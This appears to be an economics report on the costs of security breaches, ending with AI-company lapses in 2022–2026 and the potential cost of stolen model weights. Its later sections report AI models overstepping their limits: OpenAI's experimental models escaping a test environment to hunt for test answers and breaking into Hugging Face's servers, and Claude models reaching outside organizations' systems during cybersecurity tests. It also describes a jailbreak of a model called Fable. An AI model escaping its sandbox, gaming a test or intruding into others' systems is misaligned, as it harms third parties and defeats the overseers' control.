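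The usual loss after a theft of financial data is between 1% and 1.5%, compared with 2.62% for British companies that harmed customers or investors. One reason may be that banks absorb much of the harm by refunding fraudulent payments and replacing cards. Victims of identity theft may also be unable to tell which of several breaches was responsible, and therefore which company to blame.

When thieves take trade secrets, the main victims are the company's owners. Customers may even benefit if a competitor sells a cheaper copy. The theory therefore predicts little reputational loss, but the owners bear the full cost of the lost exclusivity. The Council of Economic Advisers adds that the company may have to pay more to raise money, because investors learn that its secrets are sought after and poorly protected.

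An attack that stops a service harms both the company and its customers. The company loses sales immediately, and customers know whose service failed, so a long interruption should cost the company more than a theft of personal data. The theft of a valuable trade secret should also cost it more. Breaches that harm only people who have no dealings with the company should cost it the least.

Losses in the Council's sample fit this order. They were largest for trade-secret theft, followed by website flooding, and much smaller for breaches of personal data. But the first two categories had only five incidents each. The average share-price reaction to trade-secret prosecutions was close to zero, as was the reaction to ransomware. Maréchal and colleagues found significant losses only for data breaches, which is nearly the reverse of the predicted order. The share-price evidence is therefore inconclusive,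 although company accounts show lower earnings after ransomware but not after data breaches.

Comparisons within a single type of breach are more helpful because fewer other things differ. Companies lost more when thieves took financial information, which can cost customers money, than when they took other personal data. Akey and colleagues found that pay rose after breaches of employee records but not after breaches of customer records, which also fits the theory.

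### What people learn from a breach

Fraud and breaches of personal data both harm people who deal with a company, but fraud costs the company far more. One reason may be that a breach reveals less about how the company will behave in future. In a theoretical model, Kamiya and colleagues show that a successful attack should not damage a company's reputation if everyone is fully informed, the company can raise money freely and the attack has no lingering effects. Customers would already know how likely a breach was and would treat it as bad luck.

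Real customers know less, but they may still learn little from a breach. Suppose one company in ten is careless and has a 6% chance of a breach each year, while the others are careful and have a 2% chance. After a breach, the probability that the company is careless rises from 10% to 25%, so the chance of a breach in the next year rises only from 2.4% to 3%. For a customer who would lose $200 in a breach, the expected loss rises by $1.20 a year, which is hardly enough to justify changing shops.

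Now suppose that one company in ten is dishonest and has a 10% chance of committing fraud in a given year, while honest companies have a 0.1% chance. Seeing one fraud raises the estimated chance that a company will commit fraud in a given year from about 1.1% to 9.2%. Fraud is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest companies rarely commit it, whereas even careful companies suffer breaches.

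Investors may also have allowed for the risk before breaches happen. Celeny and Maréchal (2024), in *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns*, measured companies' exposure to cyber risk from the text of their disclosures. Buying the most exposed shares and selling the least exposed earned 6.93% a year. That is close to the premium of up to 8.3% that Florackis and colleagues found, and both are hard to reconcile with breaches that cost about 1%. Liu and Makridis found the opposite for companies with exposed networks. They also report that this exposure predicted later breaches, so it probably reflects a real weakness.

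Even if investors already price in the risk of a breach, that can't explain why share prices fall so little after one. It can explain why investors don't revise their view of the company's security, but almost all of the loss from the breach itself should still appear when the breach becomes public.

A breach may also reveal that rivals are just as vulnerable, in which case customers gain nothing by switching. *Anatomy of Cyber Risk* used transcripts of earnings calls to measure cyber risk and found that it spills over between companies and persists within sectors. In Kamiya and colleagues' sample, rivals' shares fell on average by a little under half as much as the victim's. But rivals' losses rose only slightly with the victim's, by 0.14 percentage points for each additional point the victim lost.

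Rivals seem to gain customers in some cases. After repeated attacks on the same company within a year, rivals' returns were 1.1 percentage points better in highly competitive industries than in others. Customers in those industries have more alternatives, and a second breach is stronger evidence than a first that the victim is less secure than its competitors. If competitors are just as insecure, that can help explain why customers stay after a first breach. It doesn't reduce the loss to the victim's shareholders, even if rivals' shareholders also lose money.

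### Fines and insurance

Legal penalties have added little to the cost of most American breaches. Kamiya and colleagues compared the known costs of 21 attacks between 2005 and 2017 with a combined fall in market value of $24.2 billion.

| Cost | Total for 21 attacks | Share of the fall in market value |
|---|---|---|
| Legal penalties | $613 million | 2.5% |
| Investigation and repair | $536 million | 2.2% |
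| Other recorded costs | $39 million | 0.2% |
| Regulatory penalties | $2 million | 0.01% |

Regulatory penalties averaging about $100,000 would be trivial for almost any listed company, even allowing for this sample's bias towards large falls in value. At least half of the 21 companies had no recorded legal penalty.

Some later penalties were much larger. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with American authorities, about 3% of its market value before the breach, and South Korea fined Coupang $409 million. But regulators can also reduce the fines they propose. The British data protection regulator announced in 2019 that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a breach affecting about 400,000 customers. In 2020 it reduced the fine to £20 million, or roughly 0.15% of the airline's revenue in a normal year, after considering the company's arguments and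 the effects of the pandemic.

A fine that would hurt a small company may be negligible for a large one. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine found in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* that penalties for pollution did not rise significantly with company size. A $10 million penalty is 1% of the value of a $1 billion company but 0.01% of the value of a $100 billion company. In the British financial cases, the median payment, including compensation, was 0.01% of the company's value.

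Regulators also can't rely on larger fines to do more damage to a company's reputation. Armour and colleagues found no significant relationship between the size of the payment and the reputational loss. Customers and investors seem to react to what the company did rather than to how much it had to pay.

Insurance can reduce the loss further. Insurance Journal (2018) described how insurance protects companies after an attack and argued that insurers should assess their customers' security and spread good practice. How well insurers do this determines whether insurance weakens the incentive to prevent breaches.

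Suppose a breach would cost a company $100 million and its insurer would pay $60 million of that. The owners would lose $40 million, so an event study would find a smaller loss than if the company had no insurance. A security measure that lowers the annual chance of a breach by one percentage point would save the owners an expected $400,000 a year, instead of $1 million without insurance. The company regains its full incentive to adopt the measure if the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the annual premium by $600,000. If the insurer can't detect the improvement, the incentive remains 60% smaller than it would be without insurance.

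The Council of Economic Advisers says insurers may find it hard to price cyber risk because they have little data on past attacks and because many companies share the same vulnerabilities, so one flaw could produce claims from many customers at once.

Insurance clearly matters in some cases. Marks and Spencer received £100 million from insurers, about a third of the profit it had expected to lose. But insurance can't explain why so few customers leave, because it only changes who pays for the damage. To find out how much it affects share prices, researchers would have to compare insured and uninsured companies after similar breaches.

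### Useful spending and slow losses

A breach can push a company into spending that it should have done earlier. Mutallimov and colleagues cite Berkman and others (2018), who found that investors treated announcements of security spending after a breach as good news. They also cite Michel and others (2020), who found positive share returns after some breaches. In their own data, attacked companies' property and equipment was worth about 4.4% more two quarters after the attack than that of matched companies. This is consistent with new investment in systems, but growing companies also buy more equipment.

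Suppose a breach costs a company 2% of its value, but investors expect the security spending that follows to add 1.5%, so the shares fall by only 0.5%. The company could have made the same improvement without the breach, so the breach still cost it 2%. The fall in share price would therefore greatly understate the company's incentive to prevent a breach. Boards that knew how much risk they faced would already have chosen the right level of security and would have no reason to change it after an attack. Kamiya and colleagues found that boards did change how they monitored risk, which suggests that some had underestimated it.

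Investors may also misjudge costs that take months to appear. ISS, which sells governance research to companies and investors, found in *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) that shares of companies with a reported incident trailed their benchmark by an average of nearly 4.9% after 250 trading days. The average shortfall reached 8.5% in finance and 8.3% in healthcare, but these are the lowest points, so they exaggerate the usual loss. Benchmark errors may also explain much of the gap, as in other year-long studies.

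Accounting studies have not established whether the slow costs of ordinary breaches are large. According to Mutallimov and colleagues, Gwebu and others (2014) found significant direct costs but often no significant effect on sales or market share. Frimpong and Chen (2021) found an effect on revenue but not on net income. The evidence of slow costs is stronger for economic espionage, where victims' revenue and share prices fell long before the public learned of the theft.

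### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation predicts more than a small fall in the share price, so other evidence can help to separate them.

| Explanation | Further prediction | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on outsiders | Reputation suffers little unless the victims deal with the company | Fraud, pollution and British misconduct fit; the order among types of breach is unclear | Supported outside cybersecurity, plausible for breaches |
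| Customers can't easily leave | Losses are larger where switching is easy | Hospitals lost patients where they had competitors | Supported by a few studies |
| Fines and settlements are small | Legal costs are a small part of the total loss | About 2.5% of the loss in 21 American attacks | Supported, with some large recent exceptions |
| Insurance pays | Insured companies lose less | Large payouts in some cases, but no good comparison | Untested |
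| Investors had already priced in the risk | The announcement reveals little of the loss | A 2% chance hides only 2% of the loss | Refuted as a reason why the breach itself costs little |
| A breach prompts useful investment | Shares rise on news of security spending | Some positive reactions, and more equipment afterwards | Possible, but hard to separate from ordinary growth |
| Investors misjudge slow costs | Shares keep falling for months | Large later losses after espionage; imprecise results for other breaches | Supported for espionage, uncertain otherwise |
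| Rivals are equally weak | Rivals' shares fall and customers stay | Rivals lost a little under half as much as victims | Partly supported |
| Most breaches do little harm | Outsiders lose little too | Low costs for most companies; few measurements of harm to others | Supported for companies, unknown for everyone else |

Some of these explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict the same behaviour. Customers will stay if switching is difficult or if every rival looks just as risky. A share price may recover because insurance covered the bill or because investors liked the new security plan. Most importantly, the price will fall only slightly whether a breach does little harm to anyone or harms many people who have no dealings with the company.

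### Whether small penalties are the right size

The argument for leaving penalties alone is that most incidents cost little. The typical incident in Romanosky's study cost about $200,000, less than many companies lose to ordinary theft and fraud. If a security measure costs more than all the harm it prevents, not buying it is sensible for society as well as for the company.

The consultancy Protiviti (2016) objected that his figures left out interrupted services and damaged reputations, which matter particularly for companies such as energy suppliers. This is a fair criticism of a method that only adds up bills. But share prices reflect investors' estimates of both costs, and large companies' shares still usually fall by less than 1% after a breach.

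Neither the bills nor the share price includes harm to other people. About two-thirds of the notified people in the RAND survey put a dollar value on the inconvenience, and the median was $500. People may name large sums when they don't have to pay them. But even if the true figure were $50 for the same share of people, a breach affecting a million people would cost them about $33 million, far more than the $200,000 that a typical incident costs a company. This doesn't prove that the usual penalty is too small, since many incidents affect far fewer people, but it does show that a low cost to the company is poor evidence of a low cost to society.

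The right penalty also depends on how often breaches become public. If a breach does $100 million of harm to outsiders and half of such breaches stay secret, the company's incentive matches the harm only if it expects a $200 million penalty for each breach that becomes public. Karpoff and colleagues declined to judge whether penalties for accounting fraud were the right size because nobody knows how much fraud goes undetected. The same problem applies to breaches, particularly thefts by spies.

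Lost business provides part of the necessary penalty when a firm harms its customers, but almost none when it harms third parties. Armour and colleagues therefore argue that fines should be much larger for harm to third parties. For breaches, that would mean basing fines on the damage to third parties rather than on customers' anger. Larger fines, like harsher boards, would also encourage firms to conceal breaches, so regulators would have to punish concealment even more heavily.

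## What security lapses have cost AI companies so far

In November 2026, California asked a court to penalize OpenAI for harm to a third party, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers. Earlier lapses at AI companies, in which outsiders obtained model weights, trade secrets or customer data, mostly had little measurable cost.

By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the weights of an unreleased model. The known leaks and thefts involved a small company, models the developer had already shared with others, or secrets other than weights.

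### Leaked weights

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. In October 2022 it announced that intruders had taken source code. The files that circulated online included the weights of an image model it had launched days earlier, so anyone with a good graphics card could run the model without paying. Hobbyists built further models from the leaked weights and shared them freely. NovelAI stayed in business and released better image models from late 2023. It doesn't publish financial accounts, so outsiders can't tell how many subscribers it lost.

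Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on an internet forum. Meta lost control over who used the model but didn't lose sales, because it wasn't selling it. In June, two US senators wrote to the company to ask how it had assessed the risks. The following month Meta released its successor, Llama 2, which most businesses could use for free. Meta's share price nearly tripled in 2023, mainly because advertising recovered and the company cut costs.

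In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Arthur Mensch, the French company's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days and seemed more amused than alarmed. Mistral's valuation rose from about $2 billion in December 2023 to about $6 billion in June 2024.

Only NovelAI lost a product it was selling at the time. Its survival suggests that a developer can keep customers by running a convenient service and replacing the leaked model with a better one. But the thief didn't set up a large competing business, as a state or a rival with plenty of computing power might.

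### Stolen secrets

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied employees' discussions about the company's technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They didn't tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

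The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024. Three months later, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, nearly twice its value at the start of the year. The only person whose departure became linked to the intrusion was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep foreign spies out. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the warning was part of the reason, which OpenAI denied.

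Google lost far more detailed information. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began copying its files in May 2022, and by early 2023 he was founding his own technology company in China. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. Prosecutors announced charges in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began. That is a little less than the median delay of 2.2 years that Kao and Tadepalli found for economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

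The government punished the thief but did not penalize Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth about $1.6 trillion when the charges became public, so, as with Microsoft, a $1 billion loss would have been too small to see in its share price. No one has publicly traced a competing product to the files, although a rival that had learned from them would have no reason to admit it.

### Exposed data

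On 29 January 2025 the security company Wiz reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, open to the internet. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz's warning. Italy's privacy regulator restricted the company's chatbot on 30 January, and South Korea suspended new downloads in February. Several governments also banned the chatbot from official devices.

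The governments would probably have imposed those restrictions even without the open database, though the exposure may have strengthened their case. They were worried about DeepSeek storing data in China and about its vague privacy policy, and the Italian regulator had demanded answers before Wiz published its findings.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, a supplier whose software tracks how people use websites. The intruder copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some people who use OpenAI's models through its API, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. Dropping the supplier cost little because a company can replace this kind of software without rebuilding its main product.

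Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and check training data for AI developers. After Mercor confirmed a breach in spring 2026, press reports said that Meta had paused its work with the company indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. Some of Mercor's contractors sued over the exposure of their personal information.

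Meta's decision is the clearest case of a customer punishing an AI company for a breach. Mercor's files could reveal how its customers train their models, which those customers regard as a valuable secret.

### Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The company blamed human error and said the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials. Competitors could see how Anthropic had built a popular product, but the leak didn't include the weights of the underlying models.

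Three weeks later, reports emerged that an unauthorized group was using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its skill at finding security flaws. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the access partly to knowledge from an earlier data breach. It also questions how well a company that markets itself as putting security first can protect its customers' data.

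Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off the user.

Investors kept backing Anthropic after both lapses. A funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), compared with $380 billion in February. The lapses may still have cost investors money. If they had lowered the valuation by 1%, investors would have lost almost $10 billion, but nobody could detect that loss within a rise of $585 billion.

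In early April Anthropic also began an effort to improve its security, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and the work took three months, their time alone would have cost about $19 million. The delay to new products may have cost much more.

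This effort started within days of the source-code leak, but Anthropic gives other reasons for it. The company says Mythos had made it a target for well-resourced attackers, and that its use of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had outgrown its controls. Counting the whole cost as a penalty for the leak would therefore be wrong.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. It disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its experimental models were responsible (Fortune, 2026). The models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount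 of private data. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had responded inadequately to earlier warnings.

Hugging Face had to investigate and repair systems that another company's product had damaged. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing to help build defences against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI reportedly has sales of about $50 billion a year, so $100 million is less than one day's revenue.

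Fortune reported that other AI executives also demanded more information and that OpenAI promised to publish a technical report. In August, a coalition of 15 states pressed the company for an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, according to City & State PA (2026).

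California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights of the general public. He wants the court to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

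The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. It lists other alleged intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including some into foreign government databases that hold health information, and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues for making OpenAI internalize an externality, saying that people and organizations who use the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

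OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The size of any penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If the court counted each admitted loss of control as a violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. If it instead counted each of a million Californians who had relied on misleading promises about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Court-ordered changes could cost more than either sum if they slowed the development of new models.

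At least eight other states had already brought separate lawsuits over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. A fall in OpenAI's value or sales after November could reflect any of these cases.

### Intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organization's data.

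Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified the organizations four days later. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, although the earliest dated to April. Without the review, Anthropic might never have faced consequences.

The known consequences are mostly delays and extra work. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block attempts to escape. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. The company hasn't given a dollar figure for the delay.

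The incidents didn't prevent Anthropic from completing a record stock market listing less than four months later. It raised $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026).

### The government restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order didn't follow a theft or an intrusion. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

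Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The company had seen a demonstration of the technique that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other companies' public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

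Media reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found that rephrasing a question could make Fable reveal information about software flaws. Roytburg's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026) reported that the researchers took their findings to the White House. One report also mentioned suspicions that Chinese developers were training their own models on Fable's answers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government didn't publish the order when it issued it. The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation for the order, but it is based on press reports and Anthropic's account.

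The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The dispute did not involve a breach, and no publicly known security lapse has cost Anthropic a comparable share of a customer's business.

In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic promised to give the government access to its most advanced models before release and to set up teams to work on the government's security concerns. It also added a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

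Nobody has published a reliable measure of what the suspension cost. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and two revenue figures taken more than two months apart can't isolate the effect of 19 days without it, as Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out. Anthropic's sales averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter. Losing 5% of that for 19 days would have cost the company about $175 million, or 1% of the quarter's revenue.

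A contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before the company listed fell 3.7% after the order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. The same percentage fall in Anthropic's May valuation would be about $36 billion. But traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, so a few of them could have moved the price.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to estimate the damage by updating an earlier forecast.

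| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing by 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |

The forecaster thought Anthropic had a 10% chance of falling below the low estimate. The median rose because SpaceX's shares had done well after its listing. After the government lifted the order, the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they make sense if the main harm was a higher risk of a very bad outcome. Anthropic then listed about four weeks before the date forecast during the suspension.

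Future restrictions could still be costly. Anthropic's prospectus warned that government actions could hurt its revenue and reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But fear of another jailbreak order mainly gives a developer a reason to strengthen its filters and stay on good terms with the government. It gives less reason to protect the model's weights, because a thief who has them can remove the filters.

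Security measures can also drive customers away. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this has "real costs for us with customers". A developer considering such a measure has to weigh these immediate costs against a penalty it may never face.

### Penalties from customers, investors and governments

The table lists the consequences that had become public by early December 2026. "None known" means only that no penalty had come to light.

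| Event | Customers | Investors | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's leaked weights, 2022 | Could run the model for free; losses unknown | No share price | None known |
| Meta's LLaMA leak, 2023 | The model was already free | No visible effect | Letter from two senators |
| Mistral's leaked model, 2024 | None known | Valuation about tripled between December 2023 and June 2024 | None known |
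| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | None known | Raised $6.6 billion after the news broke | None known |
| Theft from Google, 2022–23 | None known | Too small to detect | Prosecuted the thief |
| DeepSeek's open database, 2025 | Unknown | No share price | Restrictions, mainly for other reasons |
| Breach at Mixpanel, 2025 | OpenAI dropped the supplier | No share price | None known |
| Breach at Mercor, 2026 | Meta paused its work | No share price | None known |
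| Anthropic's source code and access to Mythos, 2026 | None known | Valuation rose to $965 billion in May | None known |
| OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, 2026 | No loss established | No share price | Demands from 15 states; lawsuit by California |
| Intrusions by Claude models, 2026 | No loss established | Record listing in November | None known |
| Fable and Mythos restrictions, 2026 (not a breach) | Lost access for up to 19 days | Small fall in a thinly traded contract | Export controls for 18 days |

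The two suppliers, Mixpanel and Mercor, are the only companies in the table that visibly lost business from other companies because of a breach. Their customers had reason to fear for their own data and could stop working with them fairly easily. Governments responded most heavily to concerns about what a model might do to other people. Investors showed little reaction to any of the incidents, but their reaction is the hardest to observe.

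### Why the record is hard to read

Rapid growth can hide a large loss of customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, according to its securities filings, which is equivalent to steady growth of about 23% a month. If a lapse had suddenly driven away customers who made up a tenth of its sales, growth at that rate would have made up the loss in about two weeks. Quarterly revenue at the end of the year would have been $17 billion instead of $18.9 billion, and outsiders would have had no way to know about the $1.9 billion difference.

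OpenAI's revenue figures are just as hard to interpret, though they look more like evidence of a penalty. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The figures don't show that the Hugging Face incident caused the pause, and OpenAI was also facing strong competition from new models by Anthropic and Google.

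In September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was widely reported as $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. This difference in accounting methods makes the change look even worse, because it creates an apparent fall of almost 30% since September.

Most of these companies also had no share price when the lapses occurred. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company's shares had no public market before its November offering. Private funding rounds are a poor substitute because they happen months apart and reflect everything investors have learned in between. Meta and Alphabet had listed shares, but both companies were too large for a modest loss to show in the share price.

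The July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from those in most breach studies because the developers' own models were the intruders and the direct victims were other organizations. Customers might not care about harm to strangers, but they could reasonably worry that a model that ignores limits during a test would do the same inside their own systems. Any penalty would then reflect doubts about the product, and would be weak evidence of what a developer would lose if someone stole its weights.

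Researchers can now observe at least one leading developer's share price. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). An event study with a 120-day estimation period will be possible from about mid-May 2027. Until then, researchers can only estimate a breach's effect by subtracting the market's return from Anthropic's.

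Even then, only very large losses will be detectable in one company's share price. If Anthropic's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3% a day, which would not be unusual for a newly listed technology company, the standard error over three days will be about 5.2%. A breach that cost shareholders $15 billion, or 1% of a $1.5 trillion company, would produce a t-statistic of only −0.2.

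## How much of the cost of stolen model weights a developer would bear

A 1% loss is too small to detect in Anthropic's share price, so estimating the cost of stolen weights means adding up its parts. Anthropic is a convenient example because it now publishes its accounts. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year. This estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps half of its revenue after paying for the computing to serve customers.

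### The developer's own costs

Target's breach cost it $292 million directly. Equifax, which rebuilt much of its technology after its breach, had recorded about $1.4 billion in costs by spring 2019, including legal costs. A developer that lost only its weights wouldn't have to notify millions of people, but it would have to find out how the intruders got in and check every machine that held a copy. Anthropic could easily afford this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash in October at $131 billion, about 90 times Equifax's bill. Taking its models offline during the search would cost up to $185 million a day in sales.

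The profit a developer loses to whoever uses the stolen weights could be far larger, or zero, depending on how many customers the thief takes and for how long.

| What the thief does | Sales lost | Profit lost | Share of $965 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sells access to the model | None | None | 0% |
| Takes 5% of sales for six months | $1.7 billion | $0.85 billion | 0.09% |
| Takes 20% of sales for six months | $6.8 billion | $3.4 billion | 0.35% |
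| Takes 20% of sales for three years | $40.8 billion | $20.4 billion | 2.1% |

The short periods are realistic if the thief gets only one model. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in 2026, and a stolen copy would have fallen behind just as quickly. The thief would also need enough chips to serve customers. But a stolen model can help build its successor, which would make the loss last longer. Mowshowitz describes using AI to build better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

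Investors care about whether a developer's model is better than its competitors'. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' for much of the company's slower growth in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 45%. The company's implied value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the figures, or roughly $39 billion at May's valuation. He thinks the fall would have been larger if traders hadn't already known about the problem. A rival with a copy of Anthropic's best model could eliminate the same kind of advantage. The revenue figures also reflected other problems, however, such as customers' dislike of the rule that lets Anthropic keep their Fable data.

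Other customers might leave because they no longer trust the developer. SolarWinds lost perhaps 3% to 5% of the maintenance revenue due for renewal in its worst year. Losing the same percentages of annual sales would reduce Anthropic's profit by $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion. Anthropic's loss would probably be smaller, because SolarWinds' attackers had entered customers' own networks.

Anthropic may be more exposed than other developers, though. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to its brand and listed damaged trust among business customers as a risk for investors. The analyst was discussing models that misbehave, but stolen weights would also embarrass a company that presents itself as careful.

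Governments could do more damage to a developer than customers could. The June order that kept Fable off the market for 19 days didn't follow a theft, but it showed how quickly officials can act. A 30-day ban on all of Anthropic's sales after a theft would cost the company about $5.6 billion in revenue and $2.8 billion in profit. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that restrictions like those in June could return, last longer or cover more models. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that he expected the standoff to end within days and recur six weeks later.

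A dispute with a government can also deter private customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could hurt its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a foreign state stole the weights, however, officials might treat the developer as a victim, as they treated Google.

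The effects on staff and funding are mostly guesswork. Huang and Wang found that breached companies paid 0.4 percentage points more on their borrowing. If a theft had the same effect on $100 billion of borrowing by Anthropic, it would cost the company $400 million a year. Raising the pay of 5,000 employees by $50,000 each to keep them from leaving would cost another $250 million. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, so it can't ignore what lenders and investors think.

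| Cost | Low | High | Basis for the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | $20 million | $1.4 billion | Equifax's costs |
| Profit lost to a copy | None | $20.4 billion | A fifth of sales for three years |
| Customers who lose trust | None | $1.7 billion | 5% of one year's sales |
| Government restrictions | None | $2.8 billion | 30 days without sales |
| Staff and borrowing | None | $2.0 billion | $650 million a year for three years |
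| Total | $20 million | $28.3 billion | |

The high total is 2.9% of May's valuation. It is slightly overstated because it counts some customers twice, once for leaving for the stolen copy and once for leaving in protest. The actual loss could still be higher, since Anthropic's sales are growing fast and a fifth of them may be worth far more in three years. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from assuming that the thief competes successfully for years.

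### What the DeepSeek shock says about cheap rivals

Investors had a chance to consider cheap competition on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best on many tests of mathematics and coding. Anyone could download the weights for free. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier research and experiments.

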